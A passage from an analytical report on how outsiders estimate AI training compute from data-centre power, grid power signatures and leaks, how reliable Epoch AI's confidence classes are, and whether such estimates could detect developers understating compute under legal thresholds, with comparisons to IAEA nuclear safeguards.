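combined factor = exp(√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 3.2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.4)²)) ≈ 4.5

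Squaring gives the largest errors most of the weight, so the share of the site and the length of the run account for nearly four-fifths of the total. Knowing the IT power exactly would reduce the combined factor only from 4.5 to 4.3. Knowing the IT power, chip type, utilisation and number format exactly would still leave a factor of 3.8. Knowing only the share and the length exactly would reduce the factor to 2.

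Using the middle value of every range gives an estimate of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP for the 100 MW site. This is lower than in the first example, despite the faster chips, because only about a third of the site is used for the model. The interval runs from roughly 3 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26, so all of it is above the European threshold of 10^25, but the American threshold is near the middle.

Some of the errors are correlated and partly cancel, so 4.5 may be slightly too high. A developer that gives a model fewer chips will probably train it for longer, and DeepSeek's 8-bit run reached a smaller share of peak 8-bit performance than other runs reach of peak 16-bit performance.

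A more serious assumption is that the site took part in exactly one large training run, which took place nowhere else. If the site only served users, the true figure is zero, which no error factor can cover. If the run might have used up to three sites of the same size, the range for the share becomes 10 to 300 per cent of one site, and the combined error factor rises to about 7.

### Who is using the site, and for what

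Epoch AI notes that when a developer rents chips from other companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, the arrangement for any particular data centre is often secret. An outsider needs to know the tenant to connect a data centre to a model, and even then has to guess how the tenant divides the chips among training runs and other uses.

A data centre's design may not show whether it is used for training. Ardestani and colleagues write that Meta's cluster can be used for either training or inference. They planned its power supply for pre-training, the most demanding use, so the substations and cooling would look the same if Meta used the site only to answer users. The site might also do both. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data centre where inference gets priority and training jobs run on the leftover chips. Under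 that policy, the share of the site available for training changes with user demand, so a single percentage would only be an average.

Some researchers expect training and inference to be split more cleanly between sites. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) describes large central clusters for training and fine-tuning, with inference in places that have less power available. If every company worked that way, an outsider could assume that a very large site was mostly training models. Meta's cluster is a reason for caution. So is the estimate that inference now takes close to half of OpenAI's compute spending, because that much inference is hard to fit into small sites alone.

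### Runs that use several sites

Several developers have trained a model in more than one data centre at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, and says that the distances between the data centres are not public. It predicts that the practice will spread, because it is hard to get enough electricity for a frontier run in one place.

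Developers can split a training run across sites in two ways. They can divide the model, so that each site holds some of the parameters and the sites constantly exchange intermediate results over very fast links. Or they can give each site a full copy of the model and a different part of the training data, and combine the copies from time to time, which works over slower connections. *PowerScale* (2026) reports that Microsoft's multi-site "AI superfactory" divides the model, but argues that dividing the data is better where power is limited.

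How far apart the sites can be is disputed. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites analysis suggesting that the largest cloud companies could link distant sites through unused fibre-optic cable, which is plentiful in the United States. *GeoPipe* (2025) considers dedicated high-speed networks between data centres impractical and proposes a method for ordinary shared links, where delays slow training substantially. It reports a test on 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips in three data centres. The test shows that the method can run, but a frontier model needs thousands of times as much computation as 64 chips can do in a few months.

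An outsider who counts only one site of a multi-site run will underestimate the run's compute. Meta's 150 MW site is part of a planned 1 GW cluster, and if one run ever used the whole cluster, that site would supply about 15 per cent of the power. Counting all of a developer's sites gives only an upper limit. Satellite images don't show whether the chips in two buildings are working together.

### Does power draw show what the chips are doing?

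Training, unlike inference, makes a data centre's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm. At each step, thousands of chips calculate at nearly the same time, then draw less power while they pause to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power can fall by 80 per cent within milliseconds. The H100s in the 100 MW example would draw about 48 MW in total, so a fall of 30 to 80 per cent would change the site's demand by about 15 to 39 MW. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites similar measurements from large training jobs, with swings of tens of megawatts per data centre, mostly at frequencies of 0.2 to 3 cycles per second.

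The American utility Dominion has already seen such a rhythm from outside a data centre. Cheerla (2026) reports in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* that Dominion analysed a year of rapid grid measurements and found demand rising and falling about 0.4 times a second. Engineers first took this for a fault in the grid's stability, but it came from the data centre's workload. Such signals aren't always so easy to interpret. Dominion also recorded a two-hour oscillation of nearly 15 cycles a second in an area with many data centres, and a facility's owner confirmed that its backup power units had caused it.

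Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could detect training automatically. Power draw rises and falls with each training step, but this rhythm drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or develop faults. A test for one fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 per cent when the rhythm drifted by about 0.4 cycles a second.

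One method cuts a five-minute power recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each piece. It treats a strong frequency that moves only a little from one piece to the next as a sign of training. Inference shouldn't produce one, because requests constantly join and leave the queue, which spreads the variation over many frequencies. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

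The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Many existing records are too coarse for this. Meta's racks, for example, report an average over one second, and its systems log a value only every few seconds.

Hourly power data, which planners commonly use, can give a weaker hint of whether a site is running training or inference. At that resolution, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, training looks like a steady industrial load, while inference demand varies. But a site that runs both can also look steady, because training jobs use the capacity that inference leaves idle.

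The detection rates come from simulated data, and detection may be harder at real sites. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large facility, because operators keep them private, and they built their own model of inference. They assumed that large training runs have rhythms of 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second. Dominion's 0.4 is slower than that, but still within the range the method searches. Their simulated fine-tuning jobs can have that rhythm too. Other periodic work, such as processing a large batch of documents with a finished model, could also trigger the detector.

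Operators are also removing the rhythm because large, regular swings in power can damage equipment and disturb the grid. Southern Company, an American utility, now limits how much a site's demand may vary at these frequencies. Meta runs dummy calculations during the pauses to keep power use up. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the training pulses completely on a large cluster and slowed training by less than 3 per cent. EasyRider is a design for rack equipment that turns the sudden drop in power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. With such measures, a meter at the site's grid connection might detect no pulses, even during a large run.

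### Who could take the measurements

Measurements closer to the chips give more detail but are harder to get. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a later version of the H100, and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, a classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out most when the chip updated the model's parameters, which doesn't happen during inference. This method requires physical access to the servers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses activity counters that software on each machine can read, but the operator controls that software.

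The grid connection is the most accessible place to measure. Cheerla writes that grid instruments commonly report 30 or 60 times a second, well above the two readings a second that the detector needs. But the utility owns the record, and an independent researcher has no right to see it. A domestic regulator might be able to request it, while a foreign government would need an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes power meters inside data centres among the ways that states could check one another's AI development. It treats satellite images only as a supplement, and lists predicting the power signature of a given workload as an unsolved problem.

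If an outsider obtained a continuous record, it could show when the training rhythm began and ended. Knowing the run's exact length would cut the combined error factor from 4.5 to 3.8, about as much as exact knowledge of the IT power, chip type, utilisation and number format together.

The power record would be much less useful for measuring how much computation took place, because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and the data. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that on Nvidia A100 chips, even a perfect power record could not, in the worst case, rule out undeclared work equal to 1.16 times the most work the machine could have done in the declared number format over the same period.

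## How far off are the combined estimates?

An estimate that starts from a building's power is accurate to within a factor of about 4.5 if the guesses at each step are reasonable. But estimators usually combine several kinds of evidence about a model, such as a leaked chip count, its test scores and an executive's remark about cost, and publish a single figure. Epoch AI's confidence classes are meant to show how far off that figure could be.

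### What puts an estimate in each class

According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the classes have represented 90 per cent intervals since June 2024. The intervals widen by half a power of ten from one class to the next, since 10^0.5 is about 3 and 10^1.5 is about 31.

| Class | Error factor | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer published the total, or everything needed to calculate it except perhaps utilisation |
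| Likely | 10 | Another important detail is missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31 | The estimator has only a credible range for the main inputs, such as chip count and training time |

Epoch AI gives each model one confidence label for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on the least certain of the values it has entered, so a model can have a label without a compute figure. For example, Claude Fable 5 is marked "Confident" in a table that Epoch AI published with its Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, but the compute column is empty. Anyone who counted labels would wrongly conclude that outsiders know Fable 5's training compute to within a factor of 3.

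### Which leading models have a figure

As of August 2026, 25 models in that table scored at least as high as GPT-5, and of those only GPT-5 has a compute figure. The 24 without one include open-weight models such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2.

Some figures may be missing from the table on purpose. Epoch AI advises leaving out estimates based on benchmark scores when comparing compute with benchmarks, which may be why GPT-4o has no figure. But Epoch AI does not estimate compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models, so this advice is unlikely to explain the missing figures for the newest models.

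An independent audit, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), found the same pattern in 62 systems up to 12 August 2026, using compute figures mostly from Epoch AI. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems did not, including every closed model released in 2026. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so these shares don't apply to all models.

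These six closed models from 2025 do have figures in Epoch AI's table. None is rated "Confident".

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Class | 90% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 3.8 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^27 |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 3.5 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^27 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^27 |
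| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 4.8 × 10^23 to 4.7 × 10^26 |

All six intervals contain the American threshold of 10^26, so it is impossible to tell from the classes, read literally, whether a given model is above or below it. The entire intervals for Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 are above the European threshold.

### GPT-4: a leak

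*GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of a 2023 leak, says that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100, for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 per cent utilisation. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of about 300 trillion FLOP per second, so the middle of those ranges gives:

25,000 × 300 trillion × 8.2 million seconds × 0.34 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The leak's total is 2.15 × 10^25, and Epoch AI's figure is 2.1 × 10^25. The ranges in the leak allow only 1.9 to 2.3 × 10^25, so nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the leak is right. The leak isn't perfectly consistent, because the $63 million cost it gives, at $1 per chip-hour, would pay for 105 days on 25,000 chips.

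The leaked utilisation was low, partly because the run kept failing and had to restart from saved copies. An outsider who knew only the chip count and assumed 90 days at 50 per cent utilisation would have estimated 2.9 × 10^25. That is 1.4 times the leaked total, a good result if the leak is accurate.

Epoch AI's documentation classes GPT-4 as "Speculative", which means an error factor of 31, but its table labels the model "Likely", which means a factor of 10. Nobody can calculate the probability that a leak is true, so the class depends on how much the estimator trusts the leak.

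### Grok 3: public statements

xAI has said much more about its hardware, though not always precisely. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* describes Colossus, the cluster that trained Grok 3, as having 200,000 H100s in one place and 180,000 in another. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said that pre-training took ten times as much compute as for Grok 2 and used 100,000 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and rates that figure "Confident", so Musk's multiple gives 3.0 × 10^26.

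The reported chip time gives a similar estimate. R&D World puts it at around 200 million GPU-hours, which would be 83 days on 100,000 chips. At the H100's 16-bit peak, those hours could yield at most 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, they would yield 2.1 to 3.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's figure of 3.5 × 10^26 is near the top of that range.

The two calculations agree well, but both probably rest on statements from xAI, so they mainly show that the company's account is consistent.

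The "Likely" interval for Grok 3 also seems too wide at the top. At 50 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need more than two years to perform 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and xAI only started building Colossus in 2024. These hardware limits rule out much of the upper half of the interval, but an interval that extends equally far in both directions does not account for them. Whether the lower half is plausible depends on whether xAI exaggerated.

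### The record against later disclosures

The best test of the classes would be to count how many of the figures developers later publish fall inside the intervals. If the intervals are right, about nine in ten should. Ten disclosures would be enough to show if the intervals were much too narrow, because intervals that held only half the time would miss about five. But no developer of a closed frontier model appears to have published its training compute after outsiders had estimated it. The GPT-4 leak can't serve as a test either, because Epoch AI's estimate is based on second-hand reports of the same kind.

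Even open-weight developers provide little to test estimates against. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open models, or groups of models, against 24 criteria. Only two met the criterion for compute used in the final training run. Some of the others gave chip-hours or a compute budget, but too little detail about the method or the phase of training covered. Disclosure isn't clearly improving. OLMo 3 lost the credit that OLMo 2 had earned for its final-run compute. Across 24 comparisons between successive releases, models lost credit on a compute criterion ten times and gained it six times.

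Anthropic has come closest to a partial disclosure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". The company made similar comments about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI converted to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. If the same conversion holds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI had imputed from that model's benchmark scores is close to the geometric middle of the range. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the range spans a factor of 9 and the estimators may have known about Amodei's remark, which Epoch AI's list quotes next to the estimate.

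Tests on models with known compute are the next best evidence. Epoch AI's benchmark estimates for such models were off by at most a factor of 4.6 in the listed cases, which would fall well within the "Likely" class. However, none of those models was a closed frontier model. Companies sometimes publish chip totals, and Epoch AI's estimates of these were off by a factor of 1.8 for Amazon's Trainium and by much less for Nvidia's shipments.

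Revisions give some idea of how stable the estimates are, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. The table compares Epoch AI's mid-2025 list with its August 2026 table.

| Model | Mid-2025 (FLOP) | August 2026 (FLOP) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Almost none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 times lower |
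| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 times lower |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 5.9 times higher |

Four of the five estimates barely moved. The 90 per cent intervals are judgements that remain largely untested without disclosures from developers, so they could still be too narrow or too wide.

### What averaging can do

If several people estimate the same run in different ways, their errors should partly cancel. Because the errors are ratios, the right average is the geometric mean. For three estimates, the analyst multiplies them together and takes the cube root. If the estimates are independent and each is good to within a factor of 10, the error factor of the average is:

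10^(1/√3) ≈ 3.8

Averaging independent estimates gives a smaller error than any one of them had, because the total error grows only with the square root of the number of estimates. Two estimates would give an error factor of 5.1 and four would give 3.2, roughly enough to move from "Likely" to "Confident".

Better estimates should get more weight. The usual rule weights each estimate by the inverse square of the logarithm of its error factor, so a "Confident" estimate counts four times as much as a "Likely" one. Adding a poor estimate to a good one is hardly worth the effort, since combining a "Likely" estimate with a "Confident" one improves the error factor only from 3.2 to 2.8.

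### Shared errors

Real estimates are rarely independent, and averaging can't remove an error that they all have in common. If s is the share of each estimate's squared error (measured in logarithms) that comes from a common source, the error factor for n estimates is:

10^√((1 + (n − 1) × s) ÷ n)

| Number of estimates, each good to a factor of 10 | Nothing shared | Half shared | Four-fifths shared |
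|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 5.1 | 7.8 |

If the estimates share half their squared error, combining even an unlimited number of them can't bring the error below a factor of 5.1. Nobody has measured how much error the published estimates share, but their sources overlap in several ways.

*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) takes GPT-4's training time from Epoch AI's database as 90 to 100 days, the same range as in the GPT-4 leak. The leak also gave a token count of about 13 trillion, which implies around 280 billion active parameters if its compute total is right. Even if that size seems plausible, the model-based estimate wouldn't independently confirm the hardware-based estimate, because the numbers for both would come from the leak.

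Some compute estimates depend on others. Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI listed 1.0 × 10^25 instead, because Inflection had reported that much for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI also judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be similar in scale to GPT-4, then used that estimate to reach higher ones for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. A false leak about GPT-4 would therefore affect the estimates for models from three companies. Epoch AI similarly based its Grok 4 figure on what it knew about Grok 3.

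Epoch AI's benchmark estimates for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other closed models all depend on the same small group of models with known compute. If closed developers needed half as much compute as that group for the same scores, all these estimates would be double the true values. Different analysts can also use the same test data. The rival estimates of GPT-5.5's size came from nearly the same questions and answers, so averaging them would have been less reliable than averaging two independent estimates.

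Estimates based on chips or spending usually assume 30 to 50 per cent utilisation. If frontier runs now typically reach only 25 per cent, for example because reinforcement learning takes up more of the training time, these estimates are too high.

Costa raises a similar problem with measurements of AI progress. Of the 71 quantitative records in the audit, 52 came from one programme run by the evaluation group METR. The 71 records came from 16 sources, but so unevenly that Costa counts them as equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources.

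### GPT-4.5: two routes that disagree

The estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute based on benchmark scores is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, much lower than the estimate based on hardware evidence. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, with each range meant to cover the middle 80 per cent of possibilities. It based the chip count on satellite images and another analyst's estimate of a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona.

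The geometric midpoints are about 63,000 chips and 122 days, which together make 185 million chip-hours. At 39 per cent utilisation, that gives 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the benchmark estimate. Even with the smallest cluster, the shortest run and 30 per cent utilisation, the total would be 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, still 1.4 times the benchmark estimate.

At $2 an hour, 185 million chip-hours would cost about $370 million. Epoch AI elsewhere expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost roughly $500 million. That is closer to $370 million than to the $200 million in Epoch's illustrative example. But the expectation may rest on the same cluster estimate, so it adds little evidence.

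The geometric mean of the two estimates is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of the figure Epoch AI now lists. Averaging would have been a mistake here because the benchmark method, for a known reason, underestimates compute for a large model with little reasoning training. When the cause of an estimate's bias is known, it is better to correct or drop the estimate. The hardware estimate may also be too low, since OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre and the chip count covers only one cluster.

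Shared errors matter less when comparing two models. If the assumed utilisation is wrong by the same factor for both, the ratio of their estimates doesn't change. By Epoch AI's listed figures, GPT-4.5 used 5.8 times as much training compute as GPT-5. If the errors were independent and as large as the two classes allow, the chance that GPT-4.5 used more compute would be only about three in four. Epoch AI nevertheless calls it "very likely". That judgement could be right if the two estimates share much of their error, or if the classes are wider than the evidence requires.

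## Could outside estimates catch a false declaration?

Taking Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals at face value makes it possible to calculate how large a lie an outside estimate could expose.

### Setting an alarm

A developer declares the training compute of a model, and an outsider estimates it without using the declaration. The outsider raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds the declaration by more than a chosen factor, called the alarm factor. Estimation error will sometimes trigger an alarm even when the developer is honest. A lower alarm factor catches more lies but raises more false alarms.

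To calculate how often each happens, assume that the estimate has no bias and that the logarithms of its errors follow a bell curve. In a bell curve, 90 per cent of cases lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the error factor of a 90 per cent interval gives the spread:

spread = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

Five per cent of estimates fall above the interval and 5 per cent fall below it. An outsider who accepts a false alarm for 5 per cent of honest declarations can therefore use the error factor as the alarm factor. For Epoch AI's three confidence classes, the factors are 3, 10 and 31.

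If the developer used more compute than it declared, the estimates cluster around the true figure instead. When the true figure is exactly 3 times the declaration and the alarm factor is 3, half the estimates fall above the alarm level, so the outsider catches the lie half the time. In general:

chance of catching = Φ((ln(true ÷ declared) − ln(alarm factor)) ÷ spread)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above its middle. To catch a lie 95 per cent of the time, the alarm level must be at the bottom of the 90 per cent interval around the true figure, so the true figure must be the error factor squared times the declaration. Cutting false alarms to 1 per cent raises the alarm level to 2.326 standard deviations above the declaration, and a lie must then be even larger to be caught as often.

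| Class | Alarm factor, 5% false alarms | Understatement caught 95% of the time | Alarm factor, 1% false alarms | Understatement caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 9× | 4.7 | 14× |
| Likely | 10 | 100× | 26 | 260× |
| Speculative | 31 | about 1,000× | 130 | about 4,000× |

The first row applies mainly to models whose developers published nearly everything, where outsiders least need the test. For closed frontier models, the lower rows apply. GPT-4.5's estimate, for example, is rated "Likely", at 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the test would not flag any declaration above 3.8 × 10^25, including one just under the American threshold of 10^26.

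### A lie about a legal limit

Developers would be more tempted to declare a figure just under a limit than to understate their compute a hundredfold, because few would gain anything from so large a lie. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a developer uses 2 × 10^26 but declares 8 × 10^25, the true figure is 2.5 times the declared one.

The table shows the chance of catching this lie at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The last column assumes that one declaration in fifty is false, each by the same factor. The second row uses the error factor for an estimate that starts from the power of a 100 MW site.

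| Evidence | Error factor | Estimate needed for an alarm (FLOP) | Chance of catching the lie | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Confident" estimate | 3 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 39% | 14% |
| Power of a known site | 4.5 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 26% | 10% |
| "Likely" estimate | 10 | 8 × 10^26 | 16% | 6% |
| "Speculative" estimate | 31 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 11% | 4% |

The last column is low because honest developers greatly outnumber dishonest ones. Out of 1,000 declarations, 20 are false, and the best class of estimate catches 8 of them. It also raises false alarms for 5 per cent of the 980 honest ones, or 49. Only 8 of the 57 alarms are correct, or about one in seven.

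The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how many developers would lie, which nobody knows. If one declaration in ten were false, nearly half the alarms would be correct, but if one in two hundred were false, about one alarm in twenty-five would be.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a declaration is true. Of the 943 declarations that pass, 12 (1.3 per cent) are false, compared with 2 per cent of all declarations tested.

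A stricter alarm makes each accusation more credible but misses more lies. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best class of estimate catches this lie only 17 per cent of the time, and about one alarm in four is correct. Showing that the developer broke the limit is also harder than showing that its declaration is doubtful. Keeping the risk of wrongly accusing a compliant developer to 5 per cent requires an estimate above 3 × 10^26, which happens 27 per cent of the time.

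Outsiders are more likely to catch a developer that lies repeatedly. Suppose it understates the compute of five models by the same factor of 2.5, and outsiders average the five ratios of estimate to declaration. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, outsiders catch the developer 92 per cent of the time, still with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If half the squared error is common to all five estimates, for instance because they all assume the same utilisation, the chance falls to 55 per cent.

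### A lie about a site

A state might instead have to declare the capacity of its data centres, for which the evidence is much better. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power have an error factor of about 1.54 at 90 per cent confidence, so raising an alarm only when an estimate is more than 1.54 times the declared capacity keeps false alarms to 5 per cent.

If a state declares half of a site's true IT power, this alarm goes off 84 per cent of the time. It goes off 95 per cent of the time when the understatement is a factor of 2.4, whereas the best class of compute estimate needs a factor of 9 to reach the same rate. If one declaration in fifty is false, and each false one halves the true figure, about one alarm in four is correct. Under the same assumptions, the stricter alarm catches a halved figure only 62 per cent of the time, but more than half of its alarms are correct.

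That makes a capacity limit much easier to check from outside than a training compute limit, at least for sites outsiders have already found. But a capacity limit would also restrict less. An honestly declared 100 MW site filled with H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days using about half its power, and the declaration would not reveal the run.

The 84 per cent also depends on Epoch AI's error figure holding for a site Epoch AI has not seen. If Google had declared the 79 MW that Epoch AI lists for each of its Omaha buildings, an outsider with only the image and the cooling formula would have raised what was probably a false alarm.

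### Where the calculation is too optimistic

The calculation assumes that estimates are too high as often as they are too low. Estimates based on benchmark scores tend to be too high, because their calibration goes out of date. Even at the slowest published rate of progress, a calibration about eight months old gives estimates twice the true figure. If the rest of the error were as small as in the best class, an alarm factor of 3 would then flag 27 per cent of honest developers instead of 5 per cent.

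Underestimates make false declarations harder to catch. If estimates are too low by a factor of 2, the chance of catching the developer that declared 8 × 10^25 falls from 39 to 10 per cent. The benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5 was probably too low by more than a factor of 2.

The EU's 30 per cent margin also biases the test slightly towards false alarms. A provider whose true total is 1.3 times its declaration has followed the rules, but it has about a 10 per cent chance of triggering an alarm, twice the intended rate.

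Different definitions of training compute can produce a gap as large as a false declaration would. Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to adapt an open-weight model that took 10^25 FLOP to pre-train, and declares only its own work. An outsider who includes the base model, as Epoch AI does, arrives at 11 times the declared figure. Even a good estimate would set off the alarm 97 per cent of the time, although the company has a reasonable defence.

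An outside estimate can also match a false declaration. Epoch AI records compute that developers describe as fine-tuning in a separate field, while California's law counts it towards the total. If a developer used as much compute for fine-tuning as for pre-training and declared only the pre-training, an outside figure that also left out the fine-tuning would not reveal the omission.

A similar problem arises if states declare capacity in Nvidia-equivalents. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly described the company's roughly 16,000 Huawei chips as equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, finds that ratio reasonable for inference, but estimates that for training a large model, one of Nvidia's newest chips does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's. That would make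 the same fleet equal to only 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips. One side could therefore declare 2,000 while the other counted 4,000, even if both were right about the hardware.

Real errors also have fatter tails than a bell curve, because an analyst can misidentify cooling equipment, a leak can be false, and a run can use a second site that nobody knew about. An outsider who wanted to be nearly certain before accusing anyone might choose an alarm factor of 9. If errors followed a bell curve, that would produce one false alarm in 2,000 honest declarations. But if one "Confident" estimate in twenty is really only as good as a "Speculative" one, the rate would be about one in 130. The bell curve understates the false alarm rate by a larger ratio at higher alarm factors.

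Finally, a developer can adapt to the test by understating its compute no more than it needs to. A developer that has used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP needs to understate its compute by only a quarter to declare 9 × 10^25. Even the best class of estimate then has an 11 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, not much more than the 5 per cent chance for an honest developer. Small lies are the hardest to catch, and developers close to a threshold have the most to gain from them.

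A false declaration is even less likely to be caught if the developer reads the estimate before declaring. If the published figure is 1.5 × 10^26 and the alarm factor is 3, any declaration above 5 × 10^25 will avoid an alarm, whatever the true figure. A regulator could prevent this by keeping its own estimate private until the declaration arrives. It would be harder to stop developers from influencing the estimate, since outsiders often start from executives' remarks about chips and costs. If such remarks pulled an estimate halfway towards the false figure (on a logarithmic scale), the chance of detection would fall from 39 per cent to 17 per cent.

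### What an alarm is for

An alarm that is wrong six times out of seven can't justify a fine, but it may be good enough to justify asking for documents. If the EU's AI Office responds to an alarm by requesting records, a false alarm means some paperwork for an honest provider, while a correct one leads to much stronger evidence than the estimate.

A regulator that can demand records should want a more sensitive alarm. If it accepts false alarms for 20 per cent of honest declarations, the alarm factor for the best class of estimate falls to about 1.75, and the chance of catching the 2.5-fold lie rises to 70 per cent. Kumar and Manning's forecast range for 2028 includes 200 declarations. If four of those were false, the regulator would question roughly 42 providers and probably catch three of the four false declarations. That workload is manageable, but most closed models don't have an estimate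 in the best class.

A 39 per cent risk of having to hand over their records might deter some developers from lying, provided the records would reveal the truth. The deterrent is weaker between states, because a foreign government can't demand the records. It has to decide whether to raise the matter, knowing that the alarm is probably false.

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the same trade-off for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) describes how the agency's advisers identified four quantities that needed a value: how much missing material matters, how quickly inspectors should notice the loss, how likely they should be to notice it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. In 1977 the agency accepted the proposed values as provisional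 guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

A "significant quantity" of nuclear material is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Planners then choose inspections that give the required chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given time. A single check doesn't need a high chance of detection. In one example in the agency's glossary, inspectors count fresh fuel and verify it with a 50 per cent chance of detecting gross defects.

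Nobody has agreed on such numbers for AI, but it is easy to calculate how accurate estimates would need to be to meet a given standard. If an agreement required a 95 per cent chance of catching a 2.5-fold understatement, with 5 per cent false alarms, the estimates would need an error factor of at most about 1.6, the square root of 2.5. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are about that accurate, if its own figures are right, but even its best class of training compute estimates is less accurate.

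The nuclear case also shows that a small percentage error can hide a dangerous amount. Cochran estimates that a plant separating plutonium from used fuel cannot account for 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium it processes. At a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year, about 1 per cent of it plutonium, that could be 4 to 8 kg a year, and 8 kg is one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times as large, and Cochran argues that a state could divert a significant quantity from one of them in about a month without detection.

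A large AI company poses the same difficulty. An undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 2 per cent of the computation OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could perform in 90 days. An inspector comparing the company's declared work with its chips' capacity would have to account for the fleet to within 2 per cent to notice the run, and outsiders don't know the fleet's size that precisely.

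Outside estimates may also come too late. The IAEA aims to detect a sudden diversion of separated plutonium, or other material ready for use in a weapon, within one month. Cochran objects that this is too slow, since the agency itself thinks a state could turn the metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Cochran adds that a goal short enough to match would leave no time for diplomacy. Estimates of training compute that depend on testing the model can't begin until the developer releases it, after the training run is over. Satellite images can give earlier warning of a site, but they don't show whether a training run is under way.

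### Meituan's 50,000 Chinese chips

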